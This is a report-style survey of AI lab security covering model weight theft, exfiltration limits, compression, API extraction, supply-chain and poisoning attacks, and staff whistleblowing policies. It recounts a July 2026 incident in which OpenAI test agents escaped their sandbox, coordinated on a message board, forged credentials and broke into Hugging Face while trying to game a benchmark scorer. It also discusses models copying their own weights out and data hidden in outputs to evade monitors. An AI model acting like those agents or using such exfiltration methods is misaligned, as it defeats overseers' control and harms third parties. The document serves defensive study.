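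In the version of 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It says that more dangerous models, such as those that could do the work of the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, would probably need security close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic recommends this for the industry but says it can't commit to following the recommendation alone. It would delay its own work to meet the recommendations if it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

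Anthropic's plan for models that could automate AI research includes "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had begun this research by April 2026. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

Anthropic's explanation for leaving out the strongest attackers has changed. In 2025 it said further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. In the February 2026 risk report it said defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more candid and more worrying. Anthropic's models have become much better at hacking since then, so their weights are a more attractive target for a state.

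The next risk report, in August 2026, covered a model that Anthropic calls Model 2, describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and intends to use only internally. Some of the company's most valuable weights will therefore belong to a model without customers. This could make them easier to guard, because such a model can run on machines that send out very little data.

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights out of the company. Such a model would be like the insiders ASL-3 does not cover, because it would already be running on the machines that hold its weights.

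### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds several general security certificates that required audits, and it hires specialists to attack its systems. This scrutiny is better than none, but Anthropic didn't explain in its 2025 report what the auditors wanted changed or how far the hired attackers got. A certificate such as ISO 27001 is evidence that a company manages security in an organised way, but not that it could keep a particular gang from reaching the weights.

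The 2026 policy also requires a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but this review does not assess results. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if a model passes the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

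OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less specific claims. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that OpenAI had stated by the end of 2024 that it had a secure research environment and controlled access to its models. They found no public evidence that it had a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI later referred to "significant investments" in protecting its weights, but gave no details that an outsider could test.

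*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends securing the systems around a model from the start of training through to public use. The measures include logging, detecting attempts to copy weights out, finding weights stored in the wrong place, and letting other programs reach the model only through a narrow interface. These are recommendations for developers, so they are not evidence that Google does all of this.

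Anthropic has therefore made the most specific claims of the three, and auditors have examined at least the early design behind them. But outsiders can't tell from any of these statements how long a competent thief would need to steal the weights.

### How long the weights take to leave

The limit on outgoing data is the most unusual of Anthropic's controls. It uses the size of the weights against the thief. If a model has *N* weights stored at *b* bits each, and data can leave at *r* bits per second, copying the file out takes

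*t* = *N* · *b* / *r*

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or a little over 9 days at 10 megabits per second. The thief has to go unnoticed for that whole time, because the security team can cut the connection at any point.

Anthropic expects eventually to set the limit so low that a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after breaking through most of the company's other defences. It says setting the limit has already forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which has helped it detect intruders.

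*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use. Limiting outgoing data is difficult, though, because the data centre also has to send data to customers.

A connection of 10 megabits per second carries about 108 gigabytes a day. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, so the connection could send that much each day to roughly 3.6 million people. If each person also received a 1-megabyte picture, the connection could serve only about 105,000 people. A popular service with pictures, speech and video needs a much higher limit, which would also let a thief take data out faster.

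A thief can first compress the weights into a smaller file. Companies already compress models for everyday use, but only as far as the models still run well. A thief can compress them further, accept a badly damaged copy and repair it afterwards with more training, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

Researchers grouped the weights of a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, then did the same to the remaining errors. This reduced the model from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on about 1 billion word fragments, a tiny share of its original training data, the model scored only 1.6% lower on a broad knowledge test. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same repair training, so the result depended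 on the stolen information.

| Form of the file, for one trillion weights | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 32 hours |
| 0.1 bits per weight | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, stayed close to the originals when compressed to 0.1 bits each, but they only inferred from this that the model might still work. Their results on Qwen2-7B were less impressive. Compressed to 1.52 bits per weight, and with much less repair training, that model scored 48.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%. Nobody outside the big companies can try the method on a frontier model. Even so, a company that sets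 its limit by the size of the uncompressed file probably overestimates how well that limit protects the weights.

A thief who controls many servers can split the weights file and send a small piece from each. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte file, each piece is 100 megabytes. If the company allows every server 10 megabits per second, the whole theft takes 80 seconds. The company therefore has to limit the total data leaving the data centre, because splitting the file does not get around that limit.

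The thief can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers to customers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to encode a 0 or a 1. Fake customers then collect these answers, which a simple limit on outgoing data has to let through.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each word fragment using its calculated probabilities and a random number. If the service fixes that number in advance, a separate computer can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same fragment. Rounding in the hardware makes repeat runs differ slightly, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and the thief can still hide a little data in them.

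In a test on an open model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about 1. The method works only if the thief cannot reach the checking computer, and it does not detect data that leaves by another route.

Combining these results shows why compression matters so much. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of noticing the thief on any given day. In the simple model that Brown and colleagues use, the chance that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is

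(1 − 0.05)ᵀ

Over 200 days, the chance is less than 1 in 28,000. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1.15 bits each, the theft takes about 29 days and the chance rises to 23%. If answers aren't checked and the theft takes only 32 hours, the chance is 93%.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that defenders can use compression too. Ordinary text compresses very well, so a company could compress its answers and set a lower cap on outgoing data. Its most capable model could also send only short replies to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full answer for the customer. This approach relies on weights being harder to compress than text, which is less certain if thieves are willing to repair a damaged copy.

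None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out of the building, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive. Brown and colleagues leave this attack out of their model. The defences against it are locked buildings, encrypted storage and a ban on personal devices near the machines.

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in memory, notes that finished weights sit for long periods on hardware that belongs to cloud companies. Other customers' programs on the same hardware, or someone who taps the connections between chips, might be able to read the weights. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. It requires these partners to have equivalent security controls, so the protection of its weights depends partly on how well other companies apply those controls.

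### Leaked weights and stolen designs

The best-known leak of weights from a large developer happened without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion weights, about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented the leak, because Meta had sent the copies out deliberately. Meta could have prevented it by letting researchers use the models on its own machines. A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights, which Brown and colleagues found to be cheap and fairly hard to remove. If Meta had put a different watermark in each recipient's copy, it could have traced the leak to its source.

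The other two well-known cases from that period involved knowledge rather than weights. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public.

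How the hacker got in is not public, so it is hard to say whether better login security would have been enough. Limiting who could read technical discussions would have reduced the damage. A limit on outgoing data would have been almost useless, because years of chat messages take up far less space than a set of weights.

In the third case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. American prosecutors said he did this for about a year from May 2022, while secretly working with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work. In January 2026, a jury in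 San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Ding used his own login and ordinary software, so rules against unapproved programs or stolen passwords would not have stopped him. Blocking uploads to personal accounts might have stopped him, as might dividing the material so that no one engineer could open so much of it. The files came to thousands of pages. At 100 kilobytes a page, a high estimate, 2,000 pages would take up 200 megabytes and upload in under three minutes at 10 megabits per second.

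Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard focuses on model weights, though the company says its wider security programme also covers other secrets. A developer that fully met the standard might therefore still have been vulnerable to thefts like those at OpenAI and Google.

### Extraction through the public interface

An attacker can also learn something about the weights without breaking in. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of several OpenAI models by sending queries through the public interface.

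In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, into a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying *h* by a large table of weights, *W*:

*z* = *W* · *h*

The list *z* may contain 100,000 scores, but they all come from only *d* numbers. An attacker who collects more than *d* complete lists will find that the later ones are combinations of the earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives *d*, the model's width. The attacker can also recover *W* from the lists, except for a change of coordinates that the attacker can't determine.

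OpenAI's interface showed the scores of only the top few fragments, but it let users raise the score of any fragment they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this to bring each fragment to the top in turn and work out the rest of the list. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, this cost less than $20.

The attack recovers a very small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and *d* equal to 10,000, *W* has 1 billion weights, or 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. Nobody could run the model with *W* alone. The attack mattered because it recovered real weights and a design detail that the developer had kept secret.

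The useful control here is to limit what the interface returns. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also suggests that developers detect such attempts and limit how often a user can send requests. Evaluators want the scores for deeper testing, so a company that hides them from everyone makes its models harder to check.

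### Contractors with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts the incident from the August risk report. The contractors, who worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, had exploited a flaw to get an API key (a code that lets a program use a model over the internet) and used it on models outside their assigned work.

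One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks by then. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

None of Anthropic's main protections for weights would have prevented this, because the contractors used the model without taking its weights. Keys that work only for assigned models would have helped, as would an alarm when a contractor's account started using a model the contractor had no reason to use. While their access lasted, the contractors could use an advanced model without its biological safeguards, which is much of what a weight thief wants. But Anthropic could end their access, which it could not do with stolen weights.

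### Thefts that nobody knows about

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a frontier developer and stealing the complete weights of a leading model, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a spy agency has reason to keep quiet. A developer may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about the theft of its messages. Google did not discover Ding's copying until months after most of it had happened, and Anthropic found out about its contractors only through a tip.

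Some arithmetic shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and that such a theft would become public 20% of the time. After hearing of no theft, the chance should fall only to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

If thefts became public 90% of the time, the same lack of reports would reduce it to about 4%. The 30% is only an example. But the lower discovery rate is more realistic for the attackers who matter most, because the experts RAND interviewed thought the vast majority of major state operations stay secret.

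### Sixteen companies' disclosures

Outsiders can't count thefts, but they can check what companies say about their defences. Wang and colleagues checked this for the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed about 76% of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

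Three of the questions concerned weight security: whether the company described its protections for weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to the staff who needed it. The average score was 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments, compared with 53% across all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9% in one passage, but only 17% fits the individual scores, which add up to 8 points out of 48.)

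These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reasons not to publish. Meta had published the weights of its best models, and several others of the eleven companies mainly built products on other companies' models, so they had little to guard. A point doesn't prove much either, since the researchers accepted the company's own documents as evidence. Anthropic was the only company to get the point for an insider programme, and a few months later it excluded the insiders with the most access to its weights from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

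The low average still matters because the companies asked the public to trust their commitments, and most gave the public no basis for that trust. For each of the three questions, at least one company had answered publicly, so secrecy can't fully explain why the others didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments require a public report within, for example, six months, in a form that outsiders can verify. For weight security, a company could let an auditor test its limit on outgoing data and publish how many days a theft would take, without revealing how the limit works.

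## The attack on Hugging Face and the supply chain of model files

Developers who want an openly released model usually download it from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its site also runs small applications, called Spaces, where people can try models. Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most take a published one, train it a little further on their own data and often publish the result for others to build on. Many programs fetch a model from the site automatically the first time they run. An intruder who altered a popular file there could reach many companies without attacking any of them directly.

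The July 2026 intrusion went much further than an earlier breach of Hugging Face in 2024. In that breach, an intruder gained access to passwords and keys that users had stored for their Spaces (Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*).

### The July attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks, each with a hidden string to retrieve. The agents ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores copies of software packages.

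METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They combined previously unknown software flaws with login details left exposed online, and got in by uploading datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' commands. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

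The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later timeline, and from two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
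| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
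| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about Artifactory starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the attack |

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but by then Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to signals that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. The 27 June alert seems the worst of these, because staff had already connected the message board with the test.

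Hugging Face concluded that the agents attacked it to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours they had found a way to calculate the hidden strings, but they expected the scorer to reject a string obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a string was obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

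### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its network, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts and messaging system and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed one repository and proposed that Hugging Face adopt the change, but the proposal was closed without taking effect.

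In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, security specialist Schneier (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions. According to the summary, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the American computer-crime law.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked that its published software was clean. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had obtained permission to write to some of the company's systems, so they may have been able to alter software even if they didn't. The finding rests on Hugging Face's own investigation, which outside forensic specialists supported. METR's terms excluded the extent of the break-in,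 so its report neither confirms nor contradicts the finding.

### Repairs on both sides

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The agents had spread through its network over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach staff within minutes on any day.

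Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the agents' commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators then used the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside company. A company that might need to do the same should choose and test such a model before an attack.

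OpenAI disabled the test and locked away the research model's weights. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different one.

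In version 7.161 of Artifactory, JFrog fixed the flaw that had let the agents reach the internet, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Willison (2026) counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes. Other companies that run Artifactory themselves had to install the update to get the fix.

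### From training data to a running model

After the attack, the security company Rapid7 wrote that models, datasets and the scripts that load them often behave like programs, though they may look like research material. Many parties handle a model before anyone uses it, and each step needs a different check.

| Step | What can go wrong | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
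| Collecting training data | Someone plants text that teaches the model a hidden behaviour | Filters and records of where each document came from | Planted text that looks ordinary |
| Installing software | A package contains malicious code | Accepting only exact versions that staff have reviewed | Malicious code that the review overlooked |
| Using contractors | A contractor plants bad examples or misuses an account | Narrow permissions and a second reviewer | A few bad examples among thousands |
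| Training | Tampered hardware leaks or changes the weights | Proof from the chip that it runs approved software | A flaw built into the chip itself |
| Publishing | An intruder swaps or alters the file | A hash and a digital signature | Anything that happened before signing |
| Downloading | A look-alike account offers a fake model | Confirming the publisher's identity by another route | A real publisher whose account an intruder controls |
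| Loading | The file or a script beside it runs malicious code | A format that holds only numbers, on an isolated machine | Hidden behaviour in the weights |

The SL5 draft calls for chip protections that manufacturers do not yet sell, so the hardware check is the least developed of these checks. The others depend on it, because a tampered computer could falsely report that a file had passed.

### Files that can run code

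Many developers use PyTorch, a programming toolkit whose traditional file format relies on pickle, Python's built-in method of saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading a stranger's file therefore runs a small program that could copy the user's passwords while rebuilding the model correctly.

Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a short index. An index entry might record that a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, at two bytes each, fills the first 33,554,432 bytes of the data. The loading program copies those bytes into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run.

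The best available count of malicious files comes from *Models Are Codes* (2024), which reports a three-month scan of a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese company Ant Group. More than 55% of the models used pickle-based formats. The scan identified 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle and 15 used a feature of Keras, another toolkit, that lets a model file carry its own code.

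The survey's percentages imply roughly 660,000 models, so about one in 7,000 was malicious. The true share could be higher, because a scanner misses attacks it doesn't recognise. The malicious files dated from March 2022 to June 2024. The last six months of that period had the most, though some of the rise may reflect the site's growth.

Hugging Face scans newly published model files for unsafe pickle operations and flags them, as *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes. But a scanner that only reads the published files can't detect code that is downloaded later. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a fake OpenAI page on Hugging Face that had reached the top of the site's trending list. When a user ran the page's loading script, it downloaded a password-stealing program from elsewhere. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository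 on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) puts the number of users affected at 244,000. That figure may be too high, because such counts are often based on downloads, which a script can inflate. Hugging Face removed the page.

Safetensors would not have protected those users, because the malicious code was in a script and not in the weights. For developers who still need pickle files, *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a more secure way to load them. Loading an unfamiliar model on a machine with no stored passwords and no internet connection also limits the damage malicious code can do, whatever the file format.

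### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number calculated from a whole file, which lets a user check that a download matches the original. A toy version for a model with three weights could be

*h* = (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ + 3*w*₃) mod 33

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. For the weights 6, 2 and 9, the sum is 37 and the hash is 4. If someone changes the second weight to 3, the sum is 39 and the hash becomes 6, so the user can see that something has changed.

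The toy version has only 33 possible results, so a forger could easily find other weights with a hash of 4. SHA-256, a widely used real hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. A forger trying a billion billion files every second would need more than 10⁵⁰ years to have a reasonable chance of matching a given hash.

A hash on the same web page as the file offers little protection against an intruder, who could replace both. A digital signature solves this by involving a secret key. Suppose a developer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the hash 4, the developer calculates

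*s* = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

and publishes 16 with the file. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers:

16³ mod 33 = 4

This matches the original file's hash. The altered file's hash is 6, so the check fails, and an intruder can't calculate a new signature without the secret number. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret number by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

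Agents made a swap of this kind at OpenAI during the July attack. They replaced a trusted software image (a ready-made package of programs) in Artifactory with their own, under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer had run the substitute. A computer that requested the original image by its hash instead of its name would have rejected the substitute.

Signatures can't be trusted once someone steals the signing key. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials and forged administrator credentials for themselves. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key material in files the earlier agents had left behind and forged more credentials, which Artifactory also accepted. The forged signatures were mathematically valid, so only replacing the key would have made them useless.

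Users also have to know whose key they are trusting. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified Hugging Face account in a company's name. Some of the company's employees found the account and joined it. A valid signature from such an account would prove only that the account's owner had signed the file.

A developer could also publish a signed record of a model's history, or provenance, with hashes of the training data, the training code and each checkpoint. An auditor could later use it to confirm which data went into which model. The record makes it harder to swap a dataset unnoticed halfway through training, but it can't reveal a problem in the data that the developer hashed at the start. A signature on a finished model also doesn't show that the model is free of hidden behaviour, because a developer who unknowingly trained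 on tainted data would still sign the model.

### Planted training data

An attacker can poison a model without altering its file, by publishing documents that a developer later collects for training. The attacker usually wants to give the model a backdoor that a certain phrase triggers. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

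Researchers from Anthropic, the UK institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion word fragments, mixing in planted documents. In the main experiment, about 250 planted documents were enough to teach a model of any tested size to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

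Under the old assumption, an attacker would have needed about 43 times as many documents for the largest dataset as for the smallest. At 1,000 fragments each, 250 documents would make up about one millionth of the largest dataset. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but an attacker still has to get a developer to collect them.

The experiment's result might not hold for a frontier model, which may have a trillion weights, about 77 times as many as the largest model tested. The experiment also trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code might need more documents, and later safety training might weaken it.

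The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Contractors write and grade many of the examples that developers use at that stage. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in 2026 misused their access to run a model, but a contractor with no unusual access could plant poisoned examples by doing the assigned work dishonestly. A second reviewer would catch crude examples more easily than ones that each looked reasonable.

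Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for protecting the data. A tester without access to the model's internals will see a backdoor only by entering its trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to test them all. If a developer does discover a backdoor, records of where the data came from would help the developer trace the documents behind it and check which other models were trained on them.

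## OpenAI's staff and the right to report risks

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, according to the New York Times. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 letter to OpenAI in which twenty Democratic members of Congress repeated this account. If the account is right, the employees told their superiors, as most companies ask worried staff to do, and it didn't work. Their other options depended on their contracts, OpenAI's reporting policy and how the company had treated earlier critics.

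### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on safety. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had also raised concerns about the company's security with its board. According to his account, relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI told him that his security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

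A month later, journalists revealed the terms on which people left OpenAI. Employees receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earn over several years. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Within a week OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

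On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI break no law. They asked companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a critic's earned equity;
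- a verifiably anonymous way to report to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- freedom to raise concerns with the public as well as with those three, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and all four who were still there signed anonymously.

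The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would protect some disclosures that the company would call leaks. The signatories limited the request by agreeing that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but they did not settle who decides that a process has failed. If the board considered an engineer's warning and rejected it, the engineer might think the process had failed even though the board would think it had worked.

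OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Board members and the company's safety leaders ran the committee, so it was not the independent organisation the signatories had in mind.

In July 2024, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. They said the agreements were so restrictive that they "appeared to require staff to seek" permission before talking to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* This was more serious than a ban on public criticism, because a company whose permission is required learns about the report before the regulator does.

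OpenAI has since described narrower terms in its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), saying that its agreements contain non-disparagement clauses only when they bind both sides. Its confidentiality clauses can still prevent some public disclosures, but not reports inside the company or to regulators. Anthropic, which used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements until 2024, told the institute that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter such disclosures.

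### Reporting policies at three companies

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy for staff who report concerns. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) protected people who reported in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dates from 12 January and separates misconduct from AI safety concerns.

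Someone reporting misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of safety rules, can go to a manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal department, the security investigators or the anonymous line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

Staff are supposed to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first. If that fails, they can go to Compliance or use the anonymous line. Compliance then consults specialists and may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The aim is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation.

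If an engineer reports that a new model's safeguards are too weak, the compliance team might close the case after finding that the responsible executives knew about the weakness and accepted it. This is reasonable when specialists disagree about a borderline decision, but it does little to help an employee who thinks those executives are taking reckless risks.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report risks in AI, called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company. OpenAI had at least partly dealt with 8 of the 13 problems that AIWI found in the 2024 version. But employees who disagreed with the outcome of a report still had no appeal process and no direct route to the safety committee. AIWI also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable,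 because most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | A 13-page policy on misconduct and AI safety | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general code of conduct |
| Who receives reports | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of that policy | Board members, ethics and compliance officers, Legal, HR, an outside third party |
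| Anonymity | A line that allows two-way messages | A line run through outside software | Anonymous reports with technical protection |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, with discipline for offenders | Forbidden, with discipline and a procedure for investigating claims | Forbidden, with discipline and a procedure for investigating claims |
| Outside recipients | Government bodies, including Congress; the public only in limited cases in the EU | Broad protection when internal channels fail, by its own account | Broad protection when internal channels fail, by its own account |

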